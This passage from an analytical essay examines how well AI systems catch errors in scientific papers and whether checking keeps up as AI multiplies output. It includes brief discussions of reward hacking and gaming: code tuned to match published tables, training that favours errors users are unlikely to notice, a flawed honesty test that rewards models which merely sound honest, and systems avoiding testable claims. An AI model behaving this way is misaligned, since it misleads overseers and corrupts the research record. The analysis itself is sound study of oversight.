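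Huang had not asked for criticism, but the agent raised 88 substantive concerns about 47 of the papers. It found all but three of them only after running a calculation. For example, one paper reported an energy splitting of 571 millielectronvolts in a layer of tungsten disulfide, while the agent calculated 429 and experiments give 400 to 410. The agent's result for a related material was within 2% of the paper's, which makes a fault in the agent's general method less likely.

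The result probably understates what an agent can find by reading, because peer reviewers had already removed some of the visible errors and the agent was reading to plan a reproduction, not to look for faults. Huang was the only person who classified the concerns. In a longer test on one 2016 paper about very small transistors, agents found two problems with its main conclusion that were missing from the 21 concerns its peer reviewers had raised. But people had to help for about a week to get the old simulation software working, and a reviewer of Huang's own paper then noticed that the agent had misinterpreted one of its calculations.

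Social science is another promising field because many studies analyse public surveys with standard methods. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a paper's description of its methods into code, runs the code on the original data and compares the output with the published tables. It then revises the code and tries again, up to 100 times. The team tested it on a 1996 study of musical taste. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, its best attempts scored 74, 63 and 85 for the three tables and 95 for the figure. The AI use cost about $55. Two students who did the same work by hand took about 45 hours, with roughly similar accuracy.

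Because the system revises its code to match the published numbers, it can reproduce the authors' mistakes. If they accidentally dropped part of the sample, code that drops the same part will score better than code that keeps it. Kubota and colleagues point out that even a match reached by trial and error is informative if it uncovers a step missing from the paper.

A mismatch between a published result and an AI system's reanalysis does not prove that the paper is wrong. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI agents to rebuild the analyses in roughly 315 finance papers. For 271 of them, the agents' estimate differed from the published one by more than 10% and by more than rounding could explain. An AI auditor found more than minor errors in the agents' work on only 24 of those 271. But another reviewing agent found fixable gaps between the rebuilt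 data sample and the paper's own sampling rules in 246 papers, and some of these gaps stayed unresolved. Differences in the data could therefore explain many of the mismatches. Treating every mismatch as a suspected error would flag more than four-fifths of the papers.

### How many errors the systems catch

In May 2025, the best result on SPOT, a test built from 91 real errors that had led to corrections or retractions, was 21.1%. In November 2025, the best model on FLAWS, a test that inserts errors into machine-learning papers, identified 39.1% of them. These figures are now mainly of historical interest.

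Jayaram and colleagues tested newer systems on 29 of the SPOT errors, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 with a single request. Their own tool splits a paper into sections, uses more computing on the difficult ones and combines the reports. It found 26, or 89.7%. That figure is not directly comparable with the original 21.1%, because the smaller test leaves out errors such as duplicated images, and the grading was less strict about how a report described an error. The retractions and corrections were also public, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

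Planting errors in papers avoids that last problem. Litvak (2026) planted errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* did the same with 15 preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning.

| Papers | Planted errors | Best single system | Weakest system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 100 | 71% | 30% |
| Astrophysics | 177 | 71% | 1% |
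| Machine learning | 180 | 81% | 2% |

The gap between the best and weakest systems matters because a journal could use a weak one, truthfully announce that it checks every paper with AI, and still find almost no errors. Instructions also matter. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the coding agent Claude Code caught 29% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report. It caught 61% with detailed instructions, partly because it began writing programs to check the numbers.

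Misreported citations were the hardest errors to catch in astrophysics. The best system found 47% of them, and it had to download and read the cited papers. No other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers too but never did. The models in these tests date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones probably catch more.

### How many flags people must confirm

Somebody has to decide whether each flag is right. Suppose a checker looks only for serious errors and raises at most one flag per paper. Let e be the share of papers with a serious error, r the checker's recall, and f its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of sound papers that it wrongly flags. The number of flags per 1,000 papers is then

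1,000 × [e × r + (1 − e) × f].

The table uses the 60% recall that Bianchi and colleagues measured and treats MathArena's two rates of major errors as the true ones. The false-alarm rates are assumptions, because neither study reports how often sound papers are wrongly flagged.

| Papers with a serious error | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Total to confirm | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
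| 6% | 1% | 36 | 9 | 45 | 79% |
| 6% | 5% | 36 | 47 | 83 | 43% |
| 6% | 20% | 36 | 188 | 224 | 16% |
| 1.5% | 5% | 9 | 49 | 58 | 15% |

Flags become less reliable as papers improve. If authors remove most serious errors before posting, a later check finds fewer real errors but wrongly flags about as many sound papers. In the last row, an expert would reject about 85% of the flags.

If an expert needs two hours to confirm each flag, the 83 flags in the second row would take 166 hours. Aczel and colleagues estimate that reviewing 1,000 accepted manuscripts takes about 18,000 hours, so confirming the flags would add less than 1% to the reviewing time.

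A checker that reports every small mistake needs far more human time. At the rate Bianchi and colleagues found, it would flag 4,660 possible errors in 1,000 papers, and about 780 of those flags would be false if precision is 83.2%. Checking all 4,660 would take people 777 hours at ten minutes each, or 9,320 hours at two hours each.

Running more checks raises recall but also adds flags. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. Ten runs produce about 100 items to examine, and if the runs are independent, the chance that the critical error is among them is only 65%. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 planted errors while making 512 comments on ten papers. The 11 systems listed caught 93 together but made 3,641 comments. Many of those were probably duplicates, and a few well-chosen systems caught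 most of the additional errors. Litvak did not check how many of the comments that did not identify planted errors were right.

The time needed to check a flag depends partly on how specific the flag is. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and the mistakes in all five were real. If the AI reports that a lemma fails for n = 2 and explains why, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, whereas verifying every proof in the paper could take weeks.

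An audit of astrophysics papers that circulated in November 2026 was much less successful. It reportedly used Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 major errors. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, points out that the audit had screened about 50,000 papers for superficial problems such as plagiarism but had examined only 659 in detail. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, looked at a few of the claims and found that the AI had made mistakes. One supposed error was a statement that simulations matched observations, which Torrey considered perhaps generous but supported by evidence. Torrey looked only at familiar papers, so these cases can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate for all 872. They do show why a vague flag can take a lot of work to resolve, since an expert has to judge what the paper's evidence supports.

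### Errors that remain hidden

Checkers can rerun an analysis only if they can get the materials. Huang started with 30,779 papers that cited Quantum ESPRESSO, but only 10,926 had both a full text and supplementary files downloadable without an institutional login. Kubota and colleagues cite a study that found that just 6% of papers using a large German household survey provided code. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%.

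Systems also have trouble noticing what an author left out. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. The deletion left no false sentence for a checker to flag, but without the statement, readers cannot tell whether the authors tried several analyses and published only the one that worked.

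Those seven errors also suggest that different systems tend to miss the same errors. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently at their measured rates, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine model judges made the same mistakes so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes. If checkers each caught 60% of errors, nine independent ones would all miss the same error about 0.03% of the time, but two would both miss it 16% of the time.

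The problem may be worse when AI also writes the papers. An author who uses a model to draft and correct a proof has already removed many of the mistakes that the model can detect. A similar model checking the published proof will have trouble finding the rest. Using models from different companies helps, and Skepthical, the best system on the astrophysics papers, combines models from three. But the models' training data overlap, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

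Authors may also start writing to satisfy the checker. If a journal rewards reports with no warnings, authors have a reason to revise until the warnings stop, whether or not the research has improved. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* lists the exploitation of known weaknesses among the risks of using such tools widely. Honest authors can cause a milder version of this problem by fixing everything a system reports, because a second report with no warnings from the same system is then very little evidence that the paper is free of the errors it cannot detect.

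### Flags that nobody acts on

An error can remain in a published paper after someone finds it. When Castillo-Ramirez checked one of their own papers, published in 2023, the AI found a mistake in the proof of a theorem that a co-author had pointed out months earlier. Castillo-Ramirez says that journals rarely publish corrections and that experts often know about errors that nobody has written down. A public record attached to each paper could list the reported mistakes and show whether anyone had confirmed or fixed them.

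Because some errors are lost at each stage, few may be corrected even if a checker flags most of them. Suppose 60 of 1,000 papers have a serious error and a checker flags 36 of them. If experts examine and confirm half of those, and journals correct half of the confirmed errors, nine papers get a correction, or 15% of those that need one. Better models could flag more errors, but experts and editors would still have to act on them. Checking manuscripts before submission avoids most of this work because authors can fix the errors themselves, but it doesn't help with papers already published.

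## The share of findings ever checked if AI multiplies output

The number of published errors that come to light depends on how fast checking grows compared with output. Suppose the number of findings grows by a factor of k, the output multiplier, while checking effort grows by a factor of m, the capacity multiplier, over the same period. Scrutiny per paper stays the same if both equal 2, and halves if k is 2 and m is 1.

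Two more venues have published figures for both submissions and reviewing. Cyberpsychology's *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* (2026) reports that the psychology journal received 780 submissions in 2025, 55% more than in 2024, but its editors sent 100 manuscripts to reviewers, only 8% more. Many computational linguistics conferences share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that submissions to the service rose from 10,518 in January 2026 to 17,087 in May. The number of qualified reviewers rose from 8,633 to 10,636 and the number of area chairs from 1,415 to 1,424, so the service made submitting authors review more. The table compares these venues with the earlier cases.

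| Case | Output (k) | Checking (m) | Who adjusted | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals on ScholarOne, since 2018 | At least 1.4 | 1.0 to 1.3 | Editors, who desk-rejected more | Time spent on each review |
| Readers of journals, 2016–2022 | 1.5 | Unknown | Readers, who probably read a smaller share | Hours of reading |
| *Organization Science*, before and after ChatGPT | 1.24 | 1.1 | Editors, who grew in number and rejected more | Errors caught |
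| Psychology journal, 2024–2025 | 1.55 | 1.08 | Editors, who desk-rejected 87% | Quality of the rejected papers |
| Computational linguistics, January–May 2026 | 1.6 | 1.2 | Authors, who had to review more | Whether May is always busier |
| ICLR, 2025–2026 | 1.7 | 1.2 | Reviewers, who each wrote more reviews | Time spent on each review |
| AAAI, 2025–2026 | 1.9 | 2.8 | New recruits to the committee | Their expertise |
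| arXiv, September 2024–2026 | 2.0 | Unknown | Moderators, then authors under the limit | Moderators' hours |
| OpenAI's mathematics release | 722 manuscripts in a day | 300 Lean proofs | Mathematicians in each field | How many manuscripts people have read |
| AI error-checkers | No change in output | Potentially every paper | Experts, who must confirm the flags | How often they flag sound papers |

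Excluding ScholarOne's rough figures, checking capacity per submission fell 11% to 30% at four venues and rose about 45% at AAAI. The comparison is loose because some rows count reviewers, others count manuscripts sent for review, and none counts hours. But no journal or conference in the table has had anything close to a tenfold increase in output with no increase in checking.

### How often anyone repeats a study

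Replications are the easiest checks to count, because they usually name the study they repeat. *Estimating the Prevalence of Transparency and Reproducibility-Related Research Practices in Psychology (2014–2017)* examined 183 articles containing original data and found a later paper claiming to replicate only one of them. *Reproducible Research Practices and Transparency across the Biomedical Literature* found that other researchers had replicated at least part of eight out of 259 articles (3.1%).

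Economists repeat prominent work more often. Berry, Coffman and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Rate of Replication in Economics*, examined 70 empirical papers published in the *American Economic Review* in 2010. They found partial replications of 29% of these papers, and a replication, robustness test or extension of 60%. The *American Economic Review* is one of the most-read journals in economics, so 29% is probably far above the rate for an ordinary economics paper. Part of the gap between fields comes from definitions. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer compared three estimates for economics alone and concluded that the estimates differ widely mainly because they define replication differently.

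Another way to estimate coverage is to count how many new papers are replications. *How Transparent and Reproducible Are Studies That Use Animal Models* found none among 255 articles on opioid addiction from 2019 to 2023, and cites a study in which 0.2% of 84,834 psychology articles were replications. If output is steady and each replication tests one earlier article, at most 0.2% of psychology articles are ever replicated. Growth in output lowers that percentage only if replications make up a smaller share of the added articles than of the existing ones. A literature ten times as large that still included two replications per 1,000 articles would have the same coverage.

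Replications are rare partly because they take so much labour. Zimmer (2026) reports that SCORE, a project started in 2019 to measure the reliability of social and behavioural research, grew to 865 researchers, who analysed 3,900 papers. They attempted replications for 164 papers. According to *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026), replications of 151 of the 274 claims they tested (55.1%) gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. The percentage depends on the criterion, and a failed replication does not prove the original wrong, but when 45% of tested claims fail such a test, readers cannot assume that most errors in the literature are harmless slips.

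### The chance that an error comes to light

Most errors will have to come to light in some other way, for example when a later project relies on the finding and something goes wrong. Suppose that u later projects use a false finding, and that each use exposes the error with chance q. If these chances are independent, the chance that every user misses the error is (1 − q) multiplied by itself u times. For small q this is close to exp(−qu), so the chance of discovery is about

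1 − exp(−qu).

With ten uses and a 5% chance of discovery each time, qu is 0.5 and the overall chance of discovery is 39%. Nobody has measured q across science, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

If output then grows by k and total checking by m, the average finding gets m/k times as much checking as before. The chance of discovery becomes

1 − exp(−qum/k).

The table starts with 100 false findings. If the share of findings that are false stays the same, tenfold output produces 1,000.

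| Output (k) | Checking (m) | Chance of discovery | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 39 | 61 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.9% | 49 | 951 |
| 10 | 5 | 22% | 221 | 779 |
| 10 | 10 | 39% | 393 | 607 |

The same formula applies to replications if they are spread randomly across papers. With k at 10 and m at 1, the 29% rate at the *American Economic Review* would drop to 3.4%.

Using the number of citations for m would be a mistake. An AI system that writes ten times as many papers may also produce ten times as many citations, but if it tests nothing it cites, u rises and q falls by the same factor. Some citations cannot have involved any checking, because the cited paper does not exist. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277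 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 contained such a citation, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

The formula also assumes that every error is equally easy to notice. Suppose instead that each use has a 10% chance of revealing any given error in one half of the errors, and no chance of revealing those in the other half, perhaps because the data are fabricated and look normal. The average chance is still 5%, but ten uses would expose only about 33% of errors, and further use could never expose more than 50%.

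### Why corrections can increase as the record gets worse

In the second row of the table, researchers find ten more errors than before, but the number they miss rises from 61 to 951. They find more because their checks are spread over more papers, so fewer checks turn up an error that somebody has already exposed. With m at 1 and qu at 0.5, however, they would never find more than 50 errors, no matter how large the literature became.

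Here, a journal's corrections would rise from 39 to 49 without its readers becoming more vigilant or its authors more careless. The count can also fall while the published record gets worse. MathArena found that the share of arXiv mathematics papers with a major error fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, probably because authors now run AI checks first. If error rates fell that much everywhere while output grew tenfold, there would be 250 false findings. With m at 1, researchers would find 12 and miss 238. Corrections would drop by two-thirds, while the number of undetected errors would almost quadruple.

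A reader's chance of picking up a wrong paper changes much less than the number of wrong papers. If 10% of findings are false and journals remove every error found, the share of surviving findings that are false rises from 6.3% to 9.6% when k is 10 and m is 1. It cannot exceed 10%, the share there would be with no checking. The harm is therefore modest for someone who reads a fixed number of randomly chosen papers, but much greater for anyone who tries to use the whole literature.

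### Whether unchecked papers matter if few people use them

In practice, attention is very uneven, as the citation data show, and most unchecked papers have few readers. Errors in these papers arguably do little harm because nobody relies on them.

Weighting coverage by use captures this argument. If u is the number of times people use a finding, and c is 1 if anybody has checked it and 0 otherwise, then

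use-weighted coverage = sum of (u × c) ÷ sum of u.

Suppose a field has ten papers, one with 90 uses and the other nine with ten uses between them. If researchers have checked only the paper with 90 uses, ordinary coverage is 10% and use-weighted coverage is 90%.

The same weighting applies to the discovery of errors. If 100 false findings again average ten uses each, but ten famous ones get 82 uses each and 90 obscure ones get two each, users will expose 98% of the famous errors and 10% of the obscure ones. The table shows what happens if output then grows tenfold while the same ten errors keep their 82% share of all uses. The last row gives the number of times somebody relied on an error before anyone had exposed it.

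| | At first | Ten times the output, same number of uses | Ten times the output and uses, same total checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| False findings | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Uses of false findings | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of errors exposed | 18% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Same share, weighted by use | 82% | 81% | 81% |
| Uses misled | about 350 | about 360 | about 3,700 |

The middle column supports the argument well. Ordinary discovery falls from 18% to 1.9%, but the weighted figure and the number of people misled barely change. Hundreds of false papers go unread. In the last column, AI systems write papers that build on other papers without adding any checking, and ten times as many uses go wrong although both percentages stay the same. The argument therefore depends on whether use grows along with output, which neither measure of coverage can show.

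Obscure errors get only 18% of the uses in this example but account for nearly half of the misled ones. A famous error misleads about 19 users before somebody notices it, whereas an obscure error usually misleads everyone who uses it. These figures assume that researchers stop using a finding once somebody exposes the error. But another study by Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer found that published comments in the *American Economic Review* challenging earlier papers in the journal barely changed how often researchers cited those papers. If researchers keep using a finding even after somebody exposes the error, famous errors do most of the harm, but checking them would do little to reduce it.

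Reviews and meta-analyses are the best evidence that people rely on obscure papers. A meta-analysis pools the results of every suitable study found and usually weights each one by its statistical precision, so a large study that nobody has cited can count for more than a small famous one. The 183 psychology articles above had a median of three citations, yet 33 of them (18%) were included in later summaries of the evidence, 21 in systematic reviews and another 12 in meta-analyses. Only one had a replication. Inclusion in reviews was rarer in biomedicine. *Reproducible research practices, transparency, and open access data in the biomedical literature* followed 97 articles from 2015–2017 and found two with a partial replication and only one in a later systematic review.

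People who write systematic reviews also inspect the studies they include, and an extreme result stands out beside others on the same question. But they will have trouble noticing a modest error. If ten equally precise studies measure an effect that is really zero, and three wrongly report 0.5 while the rest report zero, the pooled estimate is 0.15, which may look like a small but real effect.

AI systems could make obscure papers matter more. A researcher who asks a program to summarise everything known about a rare side effect may get an answer based on papers no person has opened for years. If the program chose papers without regard to their fame, the unweighted figure in the table would apply, and only 1.9% of the errors in its sources would have been exposed. The figure for actual systems is probably between the weighted and unweighted ones, since *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* found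 that language models also concentrate their citations on certain papers.

When there isn't enough effort to check every paper, someone has to choose between famous papers and neglected ones. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) proposes a shared record of checks that would direct volunteers to the most useful next check. Its score multiplies six factors (the checker's competence, the uncertainty about the claim, the consequences of an error, how neglected the claim is, the checker's independence from the authors, and how much the new check would add to earlier ones) and divides the result by the expected cost. The example above shows why neglect belongs in the score. After 82 uses, a famous false finding has only a 1.7% chance of having escaped notice. If it gets another 82 uses, an average of about 0.3 of them will rely on the error before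 anyone exposes it. For an obscure false finding with two past and two future uses, the average is about 1.7. If nobody has used either paper yet, it is far better to check the one that will become famous. Nobody has yet tested whether people can estimate the six factors well enough for the score to improve on their own judgment.

### How cheap papers could shrink review capacity

So far m has been a free choice, but cheap production may itself reduce checking. Achim builds an economic model in which this happens even if the number of researchers stays the same. (Bergstrom and Gross, by contrast, trace a loop in which less accurate reviewing attracts more submissions.)

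Researchers in the model know how good their projects are, and the editor does not. The editor sees only a project's scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is, and decides how deeply to review projects of each scope. Broad projects are harder to produce, especially relative to what a weak researcher can gain from them, so asking for scope helps the editor pick out strong work. A weak researcher keeps to a small project as long as

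the gain from the review meant for strong work ≤ the extra cost of a broader project.

Suppose a weak researcher would gain 3 units of benefit by imitating strong ones, but the extra effort would outweigh this at 5 units. The weak researcher then has no reason to imitate them. If AI cuts the effort of producing research by 80%, the extra effort falls to 1 unit, and imitation is worthwhile.

The editor can respond by requiring more scope. If production costs rise with the square of scope, as in one of Achim's examples, requiring about 1.7 times as much scope brings the extra cost back up to 3, but it also gives reviewers 1.7 times as much material to examine. The required scope keeps growing as production costs fall, and Achim proves that preserving a fixed difference in rewards eventually takes more reviewer time than any budget allows.

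At some point the editor does better to narrow the gap in scrutiny between strong and weak projects. Strong projects then get less scrutiny than they deserve, which makes them less tempting to imitate, and weak projects get more, which keeps weak researchers content with them. The editor may even give every project the same scrutiny. In each case, reviewers establish no more reliable knowledge per hour than before, and often less.

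Reviewers are volunteers who give more time when they expect an hour to contribute more to science, and AI does not make their hours less valuable to them. When they expect an hour to contribute less, they give less time, which reduces verified knowledge further. If the effort of giving one more hour rises in proportion to the hours already given, review capacity varies with the square root of verified knowledge, so a 19% fall in verified knowledge accompanies a 10% fall in capacity. Achim calls the result a verification bottleneck. Verified knowledge and capacity may level off once the editor treats all projects alike, or they may keep falling, depending on whether strong and weak projects need different kinds of review.

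In the model, m can fall below 1, but it did not at any venue in the first table where m is known. Reviewers were also declining more often long before AI could write papers. Achim cites a study of six journals in ecology and evolution in which the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. The decline in the model begins only once production technology passes a certain level, which Achim does not estimate.

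The model holds the burden of reviewing fixed while production gets easier. That assumption already looks doubtful, because 53% of reviewers told Silverchair that they use AI for reviewing. They may be able to review more papers in the same time, or their reviews may be shallower.

### What better tools and fees could change

In Achim's model, reducing the time reviewers need for a given depth of review raises both verified knowledge and capacity, because reviewers accomplish more and so volunteer more. Better information about quality before review has the same effect, and it becomes more valuable as production gets easier. If the editor could see quality directly, easier production would do no damage. However, these results hold production technology fixed while comparing better and worse tools, so they do not guarantee that checking tools will improve fast enough to offset AI's effect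 on production.

A fee works if it depends on scope. In the example above, a surcharge of 3 on broad projects would deter weak researchers even if AI made the work free, as long as strong researchers gain more than 3 from a deep review. A flat fee cannot do this because it raises the cost of both options equally. Most journals that charge for submission use flat fees. Achim also considers letting researchers buy reviewer time at a market price. Cheaper production would then always benefit researchers and reviewers taken together, but someone would have to verify the quality of each review, because paying by the hour or by the report does not reward care.

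Checking tools also change the discovery formula in a way that simply raising m does not. An automated check can cover every paper, so it does not thin out as output grows. If such checks lead to the correction of a share s of all errors, and later users have their usual chance of finding the others, the chance of discovery becomes

1 − (1 − s) × exp(−qum/k).

With k at 10, m at 1 and no automated checks, the share was 4.9%. If a checker catches 60% of errors and journals correct all of them, the share rises to 62%, above the original 39%. If most flags lead to no correction and only 15% of errors are corrected, as in the example at the end of the previous section, the share is 19%. People still have to confirm the flags, so s will shrink if flags grow in number faster than the experts who can judge them. The formula also assumes that the errors AI misses are no harder for later users to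 find than the ones it catches.

Automated checking will help most with errors that a machine can find without new data. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had language models reanalyse 180 published studies. The models produced no usable estimate for 11. For the rest, they reached the original study's qualitative conclusion 80% of the time but closely matched its effect size only 24% of the time. On the studies that both humans and models reanalysed, humans reached the original conclusion in 83% and closely matched the effect size in 28%, compared with 95% and 40% for the models.

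Machines may therefore be able to take over much of this work, but a reanalysis can't show that a result was a fluke or that somebody invented the data. Suppose half of all errors are in the analysis and half are in the data. If output grows tenfold, and AI increases checking tenfold for analysis errors but not at all for data errors, the chance of discovery is 39% for analysis errors and 4.9% for data errors. Data errors would then make up 61% of undetected errors, up from half at the start.

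### Forecasts of a verification gap

The largest forecast is in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026), which estimates that the gap between scientific output and the ability to check it could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. If k rose that much and m stayed at 1, the chance of discovery in the running example would fall from 39% to about 0.2% at the low end of that range and 0.0015% at the high end.

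Mo bases these figures on the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people and records the length at which agents succeed half the time. That length has doubled every seven months, and every four months in 2024–2025. Over five years, the slower rate gives eight full doublings, which multiply the length by 256, and the faster rate gives 15, which multiply it by 32,768.

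Longer tasks don't necessarily mean more findings, though. An agent that goes from one-hour tasks to 1,000-hour tasks may produce one ambitious paper instead of a thousand small ones. That paper may take longer to check than a small one, but probably less time than a thousand would. An agent also counts as capable under this measure even if it fails half the time, and failed attempts become findings only if somebody publishes them.

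The assumption that human checking stays constant matters even more. If checking capacity doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold in five years, and the gap would be a factor of between 8 and about 1,000. Mo's calculation also leaves out checking by machines, although agents that can do longer research tasks can presumably do longer checks. Achim cites a survey of scientists who save time by using AI, in which 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output, so some of the additional checking capacity comes from the people who produce the additional work.

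Measured growth is much slower than the forecast. arXiv submissions rose by about 40% a year between September 2024 and September 2026, which would make k about 5.4 after five years. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, found an increase of 26.8% from January to August 2025 to the same months of 2026, which would make k about 3.3 after five years.

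However, growth is speeding up both on arXiv and in Dahl's figures for ScholarOne. Nee and colleagues also found that mathematics followed the trend of other fields until the end of 2025, then rose about 12% above it. The share of mathematics authors with at least five papers in eight months rose from 2.45% to 3.80%, and single-author papers rose by 55%. If this continues, more of the growth will come from output per author, which adds papers without adding reviewers. OpenAI's release shows that one organisation can produce hundreds of manuscripts without submitting them to arXiv or a journal, so submission counts may miss the fastest-growing part of the output.

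Losses can be serious even with numbers much less extreme than Mo's. If output grows 5.4-fold and checking does not grow, the chance of discovery in the running example falls from 39% to 9%. If checking also doubles, the chance falls to 17%.

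## Oversight that waits for later use to expose errors

People who cannot check every AI-generated finding could wait for others to use a finding, then treat it as sound if the projects that rely on it succeed and look for the fault if those projects fail. Much of science already corrects itself this way. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) observes that in most fields, later research or practical experience often reveals missed mistakes. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only when experiments and a better theory contradicted it.

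The approach is attractive for AI-generated research because users check the research in the course of their own work. It comes up in writing about automated alignment research, in which AI systems work out how to make later AI systems behave as their developers intend. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute say that alignment research lacks this safeguard. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more hopeful, at least about research that experiments can test.

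Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text, and failure is soon obvious. In sciences such as biology, experiments gradually expose wrong ideas. But in what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and speculation about the future, people can evaluate work only by thinking and arguing about it. A forecast may eventually prove right or wrong, but too late for someone who has to act on it now.

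### Rewards, error rates and trust in a single finding

Later use could help people train an AI system, estimate how often it is wrong, or decide whether to trust one of its findings.

A developer could train a system by rewarding it when work built on its findings succeeds. Carlsmith notes that such long-term signals arrive slowly and can be scarce. They would also often be wrong. If users expose 39% of false findings, as in the running example, the other 61% earn the same reward as true ones. That share rises to 95% if output grows tenfold and checking stays the same. Bowkis and colleagues argue that after training on human approval, the remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Training on later success would presumably favour the errors that users are least likely to notice.

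To estimate an error rate from the errors users have exposed, an overseer needs to know the chance that users will expose any given error. Suppose they have exposed 49 errors. If that chance is 4.9%, there were about 1,000 errors in total. An overseer who still assumes the 39% chance from before output grew would estimate only about 125.

A finding becomes more credible each time somebody relies on it without trouble, but only slowly. Suppose 10% of findings are false, true ones never cause a failure, and each use has an independent 5% chance of exposing a false one. After ten uses without a failure, the finding still has about a 6% chance of being false. It takes 47 uses without a failure to bring that below 1%. The earliest users therefore run the greatest risk of relying on a false finding.

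### What later use has to provide

Later use can expose errors only in findings that somebody uses, and the average finding may get fewer uses as output grows. The use must also be able to reveal the error. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, warn that later stages of research can amplify early errors, especially when AI systems produce plausible results without preserving the evidence behind them. Sometimes later work even appears to confirm the mistake. Suppose an AI system designs a faulty test of honesty that gives high scores to models that merely sound honest. Ten later projects train models to score better on it, and all ten succeed, which could make the test look sound. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to grow once AI agents design the measures that other agents try to score well on.

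Delays in finding errors do more damage as research speeds up. If an error takes six months to find and ten new projects a month build on the flawed finding, 60 projects need rechecking. If AI raises the pace to 100 a month but finding the error still takes six months, perhaps because it requires a laboratory experiment, 600 projects need rechecking.

Ten users are much more likely than one to discover an error only if they might notice different things. If all ten are copies of the same model with the same blind spots, the chance of discovery is about 5%, the same as for a single user, instead of about 40%. AI researchers, like AI checkers, are likely to share blind spots, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' errors to overlap more than those of human researchers. If a few models produce most new findings and also do most of the work that relies on them, the number of uses can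 grow without adding many independent ones.

Finally, when a project fails, someone has to find out whether the team made its own mistake or relied on a false finding. If a project relies on 20 findings and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, there is an 18% chance that at least one is false. With 100 findings, the chance is 63%, and the team has five times as many to check. If AI agents draw on more sources per project than people do, failures will become more common and harder to trace. Other users of the false finding benefit only if the team publishes its diagnosis.

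### When an unsound result pays

A low chance of discovery also weakens the incentive to be careful. Let G be what somebody gains by producing an unsound result instead of doing sound work, p the chance that anyone exposes it, and F the penalty if they do. The unsound result pays on average when

G > p × F.

The penalty therefore deters only if it exceeds G ÷ p, the gain divided by the chance of discovery. If the gain is 10 and the chance of discovery is 39%, a penalty of about 26 is enough. If the chance falls to 4.9%, the penalty has to be about 204, or eight times as large.

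Such large penalties are hard to impose. A university can dismiss a researcher only once, and severe penalties also hurt careful researchers who are wrongly blamed. If a sound result has a 1% chance of attracting blame, the larger penalty raises its author's expected loss from about 0.26 to about 2, a fifth of what the careless author stands to gain. Some careful researchers may then decide not to publish.

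Delay makes deterrence even harder. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that AI models improve over months while institutions change over years. By the time an error surfaces, the developer may have retired the model that made it.

The same calculation applies to an AI system even if it does not intend to deceive anyone. If unsound findings earn a higher average reward than sound ones, training reinforces the behaviour that produced them. A developer can set the numerical penalty as high as it likes, but the system may then learn to avoid testable claims.

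Producers of research have more reason to be careful when they also use the results. A company that designs a product using its own faulty research suffers at least part of the harm, even if nobody outside ever traces the failure back to the research. It has less reason to be careful if most of the harm falls on other people.

### Reversals and releases in software

Software is a favourable test of this kind of oversight because running a program can expose a fault within hours. Programmers also record every change to the code and can often undo a bad one quickly.

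He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes), within a year. The company roughly reached the target by April 2026, although the researchers can confidently attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI.

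| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

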